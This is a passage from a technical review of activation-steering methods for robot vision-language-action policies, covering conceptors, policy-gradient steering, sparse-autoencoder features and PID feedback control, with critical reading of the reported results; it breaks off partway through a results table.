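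The best evidence that the gains aren't luck comes from a control that kept the gate's multipliers but assigned them to random directions. With this random gate, success over the 26 MetaWorld tasks fell slightly, from 58% to 55%, while the global gate reached 80%. This suggests that the directions matter. But on the ten tasks for which Miao and colleagues list individual results, the random gate raised average success from 36% to 61%, more than half of the gain from COAST. These tasks were mostly difficult, and a low baseline measured over a few rollouts can rise by chance when measured again.

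The experiments lack a useful, simpler control that multiplies the whole activation by 0.9 without fitting anything. On LIBERO, at the largest aperture, the combined conceptor's average weight was only 0.092 even in the layer where it was highest. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a gate with that average weight multiplies a typical direction by about 0.91.

Lei and colleagues provide firmer evidence that outcome labels can improve a fully trained policy. They tested π0.5 on 15 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with unfamiliar backgrounds and object positions. At the last refinement step, they added classifier directions to the action expert's activations, each scaled to the size of the activation. They chose among five strengths using 20 rollouts each, then ran 150 rollouts at the chosen strength. Average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. On Cosmos Policy, which also predicts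 future observations, it rose from 35.4% to 55.4%.

Choosing the steering strength for these results took 100 rollouts per task, and more when the first sign tried made the robot worse. The results also complicate the case for conceptors. Lei and colleagues obtained a gain of similar size by adding vectors, although Miao and colleagues argue that a single added direction cannot capture the difference between success and failure. The two groups used different tasks, and Lei and colleagues intervened at several layers, so it is still unclear which operation works better.

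### Borrowing a conceptor from another task

Miao and colleagues suggest that a conceptor fitted on one task could be reused on another, which would avoid the tedious work of collecting failures for every new task. In the conference abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, they describe this as zero-shot transfer to new tasks. They measured how much the directions of variation overlap between tasks and found that overlap among failures predicted whether a conceptor would help on another task, with correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, while overlap among successes had almost no predictive value.

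Overlap explains only about 9% of the variation in transfer gains on LIBERO and 24% on RoboCasa. Transfer between tasks is still plausible, since a missed grasp may look much the same whatever the object. Miao and colleagues also list the two best source tasks for each target, which one can know only after trying the alternatives.

For eight of the 17 target tasks, the gain reported for the best borrowed conceptor would push the success rate above 100%. For putting the cream cheese and butter in a basket, the reported gain is 80 percentage points, but the main results give an unsteered success rate of 60%, so the total would be 140%. Either the transfer runs used different baselines, or the numbers measure something other than the gain in success rate. In both cases, they cannot support the claim that borrowed conceptors match a task's own.

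### Assigning credit to the decision

Imagine a small maze in which two routes of equal length lead to the goal, one along the top and one along the bottom. Someone wants the agent to prefer the top route. Both options begin at the same square, with the same observation. If the network's activations depend only on that observation, they are identical whichever way the agent then goes, and the contrast at the moment of decision is

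h(top) − h(bottom) = h − h = 0

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, use this example to argue that contrasting outcomes can miss the decision entirely. Averaging over whole rollouts gives a nonzero vector only because the agent sees different squares after it has chosen a route. The vector therefore represents being on the top route rather than choosing it.

Their alternative asks how the activation would have to change to make a good action more likely. For each recorded step, they compute the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, with respect to the activation. They then weight it by the reward that followed:

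v = average of (G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to action a after observation o, G is the total later reward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. This is the usual policy-gradient formula from reinforcement learning, except that it differentiates with respect to an activation instead of the weights. If another policy collected the data, each term gets a correction for how likely the two policies were to take that action.

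Consider an activation of two numbers and a choice between up (43%) and down (57%). Suppose the score for up minus the score for down changes by (1, −2) per unit of activation. The gradient for up is 0.57 × (1, −2) = (0.57, −1.14), and the gradient for down is −0.43 × (1, −2) = (−0.43, 0.86). With one rollout of each kind and rewards of +1 and −1, the steering vector is

v = ½[(0.57, −1.14) − (−0.43, 0.86)] = (0.5, −1)

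It points exactly in the direction that favours up, although the activation at that square was the same in both rollouts, so CAA would have found no direction there.

Poupart and colleagues choose the steering strength by estimating how fast the action probabilities change along v, then scaling v so that the estimated change equals a fixed amount. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The estimate is accurate only for small edits, but it makes steering strengths comparable across layers and policies, which CAA's multipliers are not.

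They tested the method in the maze, fitting each edit first to rollouts from the policy and then to only one demonstration of each route. The "top" columns show how often the agent took the top route when they steered it there, and the "bottom" columns show the reverse:

| Method | Policy rollouts: top | Policy rollouts: bottom | Two demonstrations: top | Two demonstrations: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
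| No steering | 43% | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| CAA | 41% | 52% | 40% | 55% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Policy gradient steering | 82% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% | 78% | 86% |

When Poupart and colleagues used COAST to steer an agent toward one of two routes, the agent split almost evenly between them whichever route they requested. A gate that only damps activations could well have this effect, because shrinking the activations behind a choice also tends to shrink the differences between the options' scores. However, the test is outside COAST's intended use, because both groups of rollouts succeeded and the experimenters simply labeled one route "success" and the other "failure".

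The argument about identical activations also applies only partly to VLAs. It holds for a backbone that receives only the current images and instruction. An action expert also receives random noise, which can determine which of two valid movements it produces, so its activations may already differ when the movement is selected. The dilution problem does carry over, because a long rollout contains a few decisive moments and many more that follow from them. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem by choosing when to steer.

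Nobody has yet reported policy gradient steering on a robot, but Poupart and colleagues tried it on two larger problems. One was chess, where they steered a network that imitates human players, fitting one vector each for forks, pins and skewers from 40 puzzles. On new puzzles, the matching vector multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and adding all three vectors multiplied it by about 2.2. Fine-tuning did about as well but required storing 663,552 numbers instead of 1,152.

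Results in simulated football were less consistent. For a team that rarely passed, steering increased completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, about as many as with a small trained adapter. The vector also worked against opponents it had not been fitted on. But when Poupart and colleagues fitted vectors to each team's own demonstrations, another team's passes fell from 70 to 28 per match. The exact numbers are unreliable because there were five matches per condition and results varied widely between them, but a drop that large shows that a gradient from the wrong data can reduce the behavior it was meant to increase.

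Applying the method to robots would add two difficulties. First, it needs the probability of each action. OpenVLA provides this directly because it chooses tokens, but the probability is awkward to compute for a flow-matching policy. Second, the maze takes about four moves to solve, while a robot rollout can take hundreds of actions. With a single success label for all of them, most of the gradient is likely to be noise unless there are many rollouts or more informative rewards.

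### Curved coordinates from expert demonstrations

*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* replays the original training demonstrations through the frozen policy and treats the resulting activations as a record of normal, competent behaviour, so it needs no outcome labels. It rescales a coordinate with variance a by a/(a + β). A conceptor's weight has the same form, with α⁻² in place of β, but the two methods use different coordinates.

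A conceptor applies the same directions everywhere in activation space. To test whether this is reasonable, Lee, who devised the method, collected about 27,000 expert activations from a policy that fits a square nut onto a peg. Each activation had 512 numbers, but 29 directions accounted for 90% of the variance. Lee then divided the activations into eight clusters and found the 29 main directions in each. The average angle between two clusters' directions was 44.7 degrees, where identical sets would give zero. Variation along a direction may therefore be ordinary in one part of the task and unusual in another, but a single linear filter would treat both cases alike.

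Because the method rescales curved coordinates, a fixed rescaling can produce a different edit at every point. The function that defines these coordinates must be fitted carefully, because doubling a coordinate and quadrupling its variance describes the expert data equally well but changes the edit. With β = 1, a coordinate with a variance of 1 keeps half its value, while the doubled version, with a variance of 4, keeps 80%. Lee adds penalties for stretching the space, so these penalties partly determine how the robot will move.

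The tests used four simulated manipulation tasks and small transformer policies that receive numerical state readings instead of images. Lee added fresh random noise to the readings at every call and ran 300 episodes per condition. As a simple alternative, he averaged each action with up to four recent predictions, giving the latest ones more weight:

| Task | Unsteered, no noise | Steered, no noise | Unsteered, noise | Steered, noise | Action averaging, noise | Both, noise |
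|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.0% | 78.7% | 39.7% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Transport | 45.0% | 36.0% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 62.0% |
| Can | 90.7% | 93.7% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Coffee | 72.0% | 77.3% | 67.0% | 73.0% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Steering improved success under noise in all four tasks, but only the 12-point gain on Square is clearly larger than chance would produce with this many episodes. Averaging the actions, which needs no access to the network, did better than steering on Square and much better on Transport. The test suits averaging because noise that changes independently at every call tends to cancel. But averaging did worse than steering on Can and Coffee, so neither method can replace the other in general.

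The curved coordinates themselves seem to help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. On Square, Lee applied the same rescaling rule along ordinary straight directions, a method close to a positive-only conceptor. Success under noise was 44.0%, compared with 50.3% with the curved coordinates, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0 to 12.7 points.

Another of Lee's experiments raises doubts about using variance as a guide at all. He separated the effect of the noise into the part that fell on high-variance coordinates and the part on low-variance ones, then injected each part alone at every step. On Square, the high-variance part reduced success to 47.7%, while the low-variance part left it at 74.7%. On Can, the figures were 59.3% and 89.3%. Most of the damage therefore came through the coordinates that the method hardly changes. In noisy Square rollouts, the method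 reduced the typical size of the low-variance part from 8.49 to 0.95 but changed that of the high-variance part by only about 5%.

Damping the high-variance coordinates more strongly would not solve this, because they also carry the information the policy needs to choose its actions. Success on Square peaked at β = 0.4 and fell at higher strengths. The method also does not represent time, so it can accept an activation that is normal for lifting a nut when the robot should be lowering it.

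## Steering with sparse features

Most of the methods so far need someone to decide in advance what to look for, such as a word, a measured speed or a successful rollout. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only recorded activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. An experimenter can then name each feature by looking at when it is active, and raise or lower it while the robot works. This gives control only if the policy acts on the features that people can understand.

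### Encoding, decoding and editing

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a sparse code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that code:

z = TopK(Wh + b)

ĥ = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, and dᵢ is feature i's direction. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. In the robot experiments, k is usually 64 or 100.

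Suppose a dictionary has only three directions, d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), and k is 2. The activation h = (2, 0.68, 0.74) equals 2d₁ + d₂ + 0.1d₃. The encoder keeps only the two largest terms, so the reconstruction is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2, 0.6, 0.8).

To double feature 2, one can decode the edited code and substitute the result, (2, 1.2, 1.6), for the original activation. This also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding only the change avoids that loss:

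h′ = h + (γ − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Here γ multiplies the feature's current activity. Setting γ = 2 gives (2, 1.28, 1.54), which still contains the small part along d₃. Setting γ = 0 removes the feature. No value of γ can activate an inactive feature, so an experimenter who wants to impose one adds αdᵢ instead. This is the same edit as CAA, with a direction from the dictionary in place of a mean difference.

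### Learning a dictionary from little data

An SAE can separate a feature from its context only if the training data contains that feature in many different contexts. For a language model, getting more examples only requires more text. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) uses 273,465 timesteps of LIBERO demonstrations from 1,693 episodes, and describes this as orders of magnitude less data than research on vision-language models uses. Neighbouring timesteps also look almost the same, so there are even fewer independent examples.

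Storage is another obstacle. π0.5 uses more than 768 token positions per timestep, and storing the activations at every position for 2,000 DROID episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes per layer. Swann and colleagues instead averaged over the tokens and kept one vector per timestep. They also limited the dictionary for π0.5's backbone to 2,048 features, the same as the activation's dimension, because many features in larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated. Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on OpenVLA, and in the three deeper layers they studied, only 3% to 8% of the features were alive.

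Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, avoided the problem by using an existing SAE. Their policy, modelled on a VLA called Magma, contains the language model Llama 3 8B, and a public library already had an SAE trained on layer 25 of that model. They collected pairs of robot scenes that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, encoded both scenes in each pair, and averaged the differences between the codes. During a rollout, they encoded the activation, added a multiple of this average to the code, decoded it and put the result back into the network.

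In one simulated task, placing a carrot on a plate, this made the gripper stay open for longer. A single feature, number 4909, accounted for much of the effect, but raising it also changed many other features. The experiment shows that a dictionary made for text can still contain a direction that affects a robot's behavior. It provides little evidence about useful control, because Khan and colleagues report neither the success rate nor a comparison with random features.

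### Memorised and general features

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged that 95 of 120 randomly sampled features followed a recognisable event or visual state. Many of these features were specific to a single scene or episode, however, which makes them poor candidates for steering in other settings.

To sort thousands of features automatically, they computed four statistics for each:

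- Episode coverage, c, is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active.
- The onset count, o, is the number of times it switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active.
- The magnitude, a, is its average peak.
- The run length, r, is how long it stays on at a time, as a fraction of the episode.

A general grasping feature should switch on briefly at each grasp in many episodes, while a memorised one should stay on for much of a few similar episodes. They labelled 15 clear examples of each kind by hand and fitted a classifier. For LIBERO it is

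P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ converts any number into a probability. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since reused the same four statistics, with three additional ones, to compare VLAs with policies that also predict future observations.

| Policy and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
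| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets encourages memorisation and that larger, more varied datasets produce more general features. This is plausible, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they look, because the LIBERO and DROID classifiers use different coefficients. For a feature that switches on once in half of all episodes, with a magnitude and run length of 0.1, the LIBERO formula gives a 20% chance of being general and the DROID formula gives 52%. Some of the gap between the datasets may therefore come from the classifiers.

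The LIBERO formula also penalises features that activate only once per episode. One feature activates at the start of 73% of episodes, apparently because the arm is in its home position. The formula gives it a probability of only 0.27 and misclassifies it as memorised, as Swann and colleagues themselves point out.

The SAE may also contribute to the memorisation, because its 2,048 features are enough to give each of the 1,693 episodes its own. Averaging over hundreds of image tokens, most of which show an unchanging background, makes the scene the easiest thing to encode. For the OpenVLA row, Swann and colleagues name a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but recorded its activations on LIBERO-Goal. If both details are correct, the policy was not fine-tuned on the episodes it seems to have memorised.

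A fairer comparison applies one classifier to several versions of π0.5 trained on DROID. The median probability of being general was 0.181 after 90,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a training method that protects the backbone from changes driven by the action expert. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

Swann and colleagues chose two general features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone and added each one's direction to every token from the tenth timestep onward. Feature 128 is normally active when the hand is above an object just before a grasp. Raising it made the robot approach the right object and hover without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Raising it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the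 way. Each feature had its effect in three LIBERO tasks.

These results are easy to recognise and fit the features' names well. But both edits stopped the robot from doing its task, because they held it in one phase or moved it to a phase it was not ready for. Swann and colleagues give no success rates or random-direction controls for these tests, and they report that many other features with equally clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

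### Why averaging can destroy a policy and still yield a steering vector

Swann and colleagues found usable directions in averaged activations, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that averaging severely damages the policy. Grant, Zhao and Wang trained SAEs on π0.5's action expert, which has 50 action tokens, one for each future action in the chunk, and ran the policy with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations. In their summary figure, success fell from 96% to 94% when the SAE reconstructed each token separately, and to 8% when it reconstructed the average. Their results section gives 70% and 0.4% for the same comparison. It is therefore unclear how much per-token reconstruction harms the policy, but success with averaging is below 10% in both sets of results.

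The averaged SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance, which is possible because an SAE can reconstruct an average almost perfectly even though averaging has already removed the differences between tokens. Suppose one number in the activation is 3 for an early action and 1 for a later one. A perfect reconstruction of their average gives both actions a 2, so the policy loses the information that distinguished the beginning of the movement from the end.

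Adding a small shared vector preserves the differences between actions. If two actions have values of 3 and 1 and the vector raises both by 0.1, the values become 3.1 and 1.1, which still differ by 2. Swann and colleagues used averages only to find a direction, which they then added to the intact activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues did the same with the direction of a linear probe. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Grant and colleagues. A shared vector can still do damage if it is large, and it cannot change one action token relative to another.

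X-VLA, a smaller flow-matching policy, is an exception. It kept 94% to 100% of its performance with averaged reconstructions and 92% to 98% with per-token ones. Grant and colleagues attribute this to its action tokens being more alike across positions, so averaging loses less. This result comes from the larger version of their study, which covers six models and more than 394,000 rollouts. Their ICLR abstract describes three models, not including X-VLA, and more than 25,000 rollouts.

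Even without averaging, a good reconstruction score does not guarantee a working robot. Jin and colleagues trained per-token SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5 and substituted the reconstructions during LIBERO rollouts:

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, original activations | Success, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
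| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 (last) | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA failed even though its reconstructions were better than those of the other policy, which was unharmed. Both groups attribute the failure to OpenVLA's action tokens, because a small error can push a number into a neighbouring bin and each token influences the next. Jin and colleagues found that failed rollouts typically ended with the arm hardly moving. The camera image then stayed the same, so nothing in it prompted the policy to act differently. Grant and colleagues also found that OpenVLA failed completely when they substituted reconstructions at any layer except the last, while OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous actions, reached 99.2% success with reconstructions.

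Even small disturbances can affect discrete tokens more than continuous outputs, because a wrong bin can be a large error, while an action expert can partly correct a disturbance in its later refinement steps. This explanation may be incomplete. Only 3% of the layer-16 SAE's features were alive, so it probably captured a few directions of very high variance and missed smaller ones that matter for movement.

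### Removing features often changes nothing

Grant and colleagues also removed features linked to particular concepts, such as a bowl or a drawer, and measured task success. They did this for more than 15,000 pairs of concept and task. The share of removals with no effect varied widely:

| Policy | Removals with no effect on success |
|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 28% |
| π0.5 | 54% |
| GR00T N1.5, action layers | 56% |
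| GR00T N1.5, language layers | 73% |
| X-VLA | 82% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% |

Removing a feature may have no effect because other features carry the same information, or because the task does not require that information. The robot's movements can also change without affecting its success rate. When Jin and colleagues removed features from OpenVLA and compared only rollouts that still succeeded, the hand's path deviated from the original by an average of 4.47 centimetres, compared with 1.84 centimetres when they removed randomly chosen features.

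A policy's sensitivity to removing features does not predict its sensitivity to amplifying them. SmolVLA was the policy most affected by removals, yet amplifying features fivefold lowered its success rate by only 3 percentage points. In π0.5's action expert, pushing features strongly in the negative direction lowered success by 84 points. Finding out how far a feature can safely be amplified therefore requires testing amplification directly.

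### Choosing features by events in the rollout

Naming features by watching videos is slow, and it tends to favour those that look tidy. Jin and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure that starts from the robot's movement:

1. Find keyframes, the fewest points in the hand's path from which straight lines can reproduce the whole path within a set error. They tend to fall at turns and stops.
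2. Group similar keyframes within each task, using the camera images, the robot's position and gripper state, and the time elapsed. Keep the groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts.
3. Score each feature by how closely its activity within five timesteps of a keyframe matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.

The score subtracts the feature's average activity in that window, so a feature that is always strongly active gets no credit. Jin and colleagues compared the highest-scoring features with those most active over whole rollouts and with random features. They set one feature at a time to zero, which gave these success rates:

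| Policy and layer | No edit | Event-based | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

Event-based selection clearly helped on OpenVLA. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature mattered much, and in the action expert, any highly active feature was indispensable. The method finds features the policy relies on, but those features are not necessarily specific to the events used to select them. Jin and colleagues tested this by weakening features chosen from an event in one task while the robot performed another. In the action expert, success fell by 24.0 points on the original task and 26.9 points on the other. For OpenVLA, it fell by 17.8 and 17.3 points.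 The first version of the OpenVLA test contained a task-mapping error, but correcting it did not change the conclusion.

Making a robot fail is also easier than making it behave differently. To test for finer control, Jin and colleagues amplified features in the action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At 1.5 times normal activity, one feature raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres in one task, and another raised it by 7.2 centimetres in a second task. All 50 rollouts at these settings succeeded. The result is notable because most other methods lower a robot's movements much more easily than they raise them.

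However, the 6.1-centimetre gain came from a randomly chosen feature. Both figures also come from the best of six features tried per task, so luck in the selection probably inflated them. In a further experiment on 30 new starting positions, a feature chosen by the event score raised the bowl 0.9 centimetres higher than it rose without an edit. Another raised a milk carton no more than a random feature did. When the instruction had nothing to do with the bowl, amplification did not make the robot lift it higher. The edit seems able to adjust a movement already under way but not to start one.

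On the Mobile ALOHA arm, weakening features in the last layer of the action expert kept the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. Effects in earlier layers were noisier. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of these edits because stronger ones could cause large, sudden movements. They do not claim to control which colour the robot approaches.

### Features with more than one dimension

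An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but many quantities a robot needs take more than one direction to represent. Suppose the network represents the wrist angle as a point on a circle, with 30 degrees at (0.87, 0.5) and 90 degrees at (0, 1). An SAE has to use several features to represent the circle, each covering an arc. To turn the wrist, someone has to find out which features represent its angle, then lower one and raise another by the right amounts.

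*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) addresses this with block-sparse featurizers. Each feature is a block with several directions, three in most of the experiments, and the encoder switches the whole block on or off:

ĥ = Σ₉ z₉ D₉

For each block g, z_g is now three numbers and D_g is three directions. The length of z_g indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block indicates which value the feature has. For instance, one block covers both the opening of the gripper and which side of it is in view, whereas an SAE used a separate feature for each side.

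The researchers also removed much of the data problem by training on about 52 million activations from 45,344 DROID episodes and keeping every token separate. They trained their SAEs on the same data, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of the blocks.

Their main test uses MolmoAct2, an open VLA. A banana and an apple lie at opposite ends of a table, and the instruction asks for the banana. The aim is to make the robot reach for the apple by changing as few features as possible, without touching the image or the instruction. They tried this at three sites, using 13 pairs of objects in all:

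- **Meaning.** At layer 3, they edited the token for the word "banana", replacing the selected features' contribution with their contribution when the instruction says "apple". They tested the selected features with the objects' positions swapped.
- **Image tokens.** At layer 7, they edited 63 image tokens that cover the table, using the activations from a mirrored scene. This changes where the policy perceives each object. They tested the selection with the other instruction.
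- **Geometry.** At layer 23, they added one fixed vector at the token from which the policy reads out its action. This changes the position the arm should move to. They tested it on object pairs that had played no part in choosing the feature.

At each site, replacing the full activations also redirected the robot, and the researchers measured how much of that effect the selected features reproduced. If full replacement moves the end of the planned path by Δ and the feature edit moves it by δ, the recovery is

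R = 100 (δ · Δ) / ‖Δ‖²

For example, if Δ is 20 centimetres to the right and δ is 15 centimetres to the right and 5 forward, R is 75%. The 5 centimetres forward do not affect the score, so even a score of 100% doesn't guarantee that the path ends in the right place.

| Site | Blocks needed | Recovery, blocks | SAE features needed | Recovery, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
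| Image tokens, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Geometry, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The search added features until they recovered at least 75% of the effect and then removed any that were unnecessary, so recoveries slightly above 75% are partly a result of the procedure. The first two sites needed fewer blocks than SAE features, but each block contains three numbers. The image edit therefore changes about 61 numbers per token with blocks and 36 with SAE features, and the SAE edit also transfers better. At the geometry site, one ordinary direction does almost as well as one block. The network seems to represent target position almost linearly, so a plain mean difference might have worked there too.

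Block edits have a clearer advantage over SAE edits in complete rollouts. The robot was told to put one object in a basket, while a fixed edit at the noun token was meant to redirect it to another. Over 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot chose the new target in 100% of trials with block edits and 88.3% with SAE edits, and completed the task in 93.3% and 75.0%. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the SAE's worst result came from a single pairing, towel to mouse, where the robot completed 4 of 10 trials with SAE edits and 8 of 10 with block edits.

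This edit has little practical value for operating a robot, because anyone who wants the apple can ask for it. It is more valuable as evidence that a few features can carry an object's identity through a whole rollout. The image and geometry edits would do things that are harder to request in words, but the researchers tested them only on the first planned action chunk. A fixed edit would soon be out of date once the arm moves, because the relevant image tokens and the vector to the target both change.

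### Does a readable feature give control?

Nobody has yet tested whether clearer features steer better by having people rate features for clarity without knowing their effects, then steering with each one. The available evidence suggests that clarity and steering performance are only weakly related. Swann and colleagues found many clear features that did not steer reliably, and Jin and colleagues got one of their best lifting results from a feature picked at random.

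SAE directions may have little more influence on a policy than directions found by simpler methods. Jin and colleagues weakened one feature in π0.5's action expert to 60% of its activity, then made equally large edits along other directions. Success was 99.0% without an edit and fell to 77.0% with the SAE feature. It fell almost as far, to 79.5%, with a direction from principal component analysis, which looks for the largest variation, but only to 89.0% with a random direction.

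It is also uncertain how much a feature reflects the policy and how much it reflects the particular SAE. Swann and colleagues trained several SAEs from different random starting points and saw similar leading features each time. Jin and colleagues applied a stricter test, comparing feature directions, and found that at most two of the five top-ranked features matched between any two SAEs. Removing each SAE's top features had a similar effect on success, so the policy does depend on that part of its activations, but the way SAEs divide that part into features is less stable.

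A feature that only detects a behaviour can still be used to change a policy, by filtering its training data instead of editing its activations. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a block in π0.5 that was active in 56 of 81 timesteps when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp and in none of 25 timesteps of successful grasping. The researchers used this block to find similar moments in DROID, then fine-tuned a new policy without them, which removed about 1.4% of the training tokens. When someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took 12.9 seconds to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for a policy trained on all the data. (These times are from the results table; the text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds.) The new policy still completed all 20 undisturbed trials.

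A clear meaning is a reason to consider a feature for steering. The successful redirections with MolmoAct2 came from a search that selected features by their measured effect on the robot's planned movement, at sites where replacing the whole activation had already worked. Anyone using an SAE on another policy would do well to find out where an edit can change the behaviour before interpreting the features there.

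## Steering that responds during the rollout

CAA and value vectors keep the same setting throughout a rollout. The linear correction of Buurmeijer and colleagues and the gate in DiMaS adapt to the current activation, but neither checks whether the robot has slowed down or lifted higher. Several methods published since June 2026 adjust the edit during the rollout, using the robot's measured movement, its surroundings or the recent history of a feature.

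### How a small bias grows

Suppose an edit makes every movement end 1 millimetre too far to the left. Nobody would notice this in a single action. Let e be the hand's distance from its intended path in millimetres. After each action,

e(t+1) = k · e(t) + 1

where k describes how the policy reacts when the next camera image shows the hand out of place:

| Reaction of the policy | After 10 actions | After 25 actions | After 50 actions |
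|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of the error each time (k = 0.8) | 4.5 mm | 5.0 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Does not react (k = 1) | 10 mm | 25 mm | 50 mm |
| Drifts further in unfamiliar scenes (k = 1.05) | 13 mm | 48 mm | 209 mm |

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that an imitation-learned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Errors compound less severely when states and actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), so a chatbot may well tolerate a constant edit better than a robot arm does. Both papers study the policy's own errors, but steering adds a disturbance of the same kind.

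A policy that corrects its errors also undoes the steering. When k is 0.8, the edit above moves the hand only 5 millimetres to the left, so moving it 50 would take an edit ten times stronger. If the policy then stops correcting in another part of the task (k = 1), the stronger edit pushes the hand half a metre off course in 50 actions. Reaching, grasping and carrying may therefore each need a different steering strength.

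Lei and colleagues used a constant edit to raise the success rate of π0.5 by more than 20 percentage points, though they had to tune the edit's strength and sign for each task. On some tasks, success rose at moderate strengths and fell at higher ones.

In *RL²-VLA*, Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) studied which situations benefit from steering. They blended the velocities from π0's action expert with those from a small second policy, without changing any activations. On recorded scenes, this reduced the error where π0's action was far from the demonstrator's and increased it where π0 was already accurate. Part of this pattern comes from how they chose the scenes, which were the 1,024 where π0 did worst and the 1,024 where it did best. Almost any different policy would tend to look better than π0 on the first group and worse on the second. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) reports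 a similar result for language that doesn't have this selection problem. Updating the robot's instruction during the task worked better than rewriting it once at the start.

### PID control of neurons

The most common feedback controller in engineering is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a measured quantity with a target and computes a control signal from the error e, the target minus the measurement:

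α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I Σ e + K_D [e(t) − e(t−1)]

The proportional term pushes harder when the error is larger, but it usually stops short of the target. In the example with k = 0.8 and a target of 50 millimetres, a push of 0.2 times the error settles at 25 millimetres, where the policy pulls back 5 millimetres per action and the controller adds 5. The integral term sums past errors and keeps growing until the gap closes. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot.

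*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies PID control to language models, but its feedback loop runs over the network's layers, whereas a robot needs feedback over time. The error at each layer is the average difference between two contrasting sets of prompts, so the calculation doesn't depend on what happens after the model acts.

Babu and colleagues built a feedback loop for OpenVLA. They searched for neurons whose top words resemble "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", manually removed those with mixed meanings, and kept ten. At every timestep, a PID controller reads the hand's height or speed from the simulator and sets all ten neurons to the same value, between 0 and 20. The target is either twice the starting height or a speed of 30 centimetres per second. The gains are K_P = 4, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1.

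Another controller, trained by reinforcement learning, gives each neuron its own control value. Its inputs are the ten neurons' activities, the latest changes in those activities, the previous control values and the fraction of the episode that has passed. The height or speed affects the controller only through the reward during training, which also includes a bonus for completing the task. Each task needs its own controller, and training starts from the values the PID controller produced.

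Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the results were:

| Edit | Height | Success, height test | Speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed, α = 5 | 79.1 cm | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed, α = 10 | 79.0 cm | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
| Fixed, α = 20 | 75.6 cm | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.8% |
| PID | 79.1 cm | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
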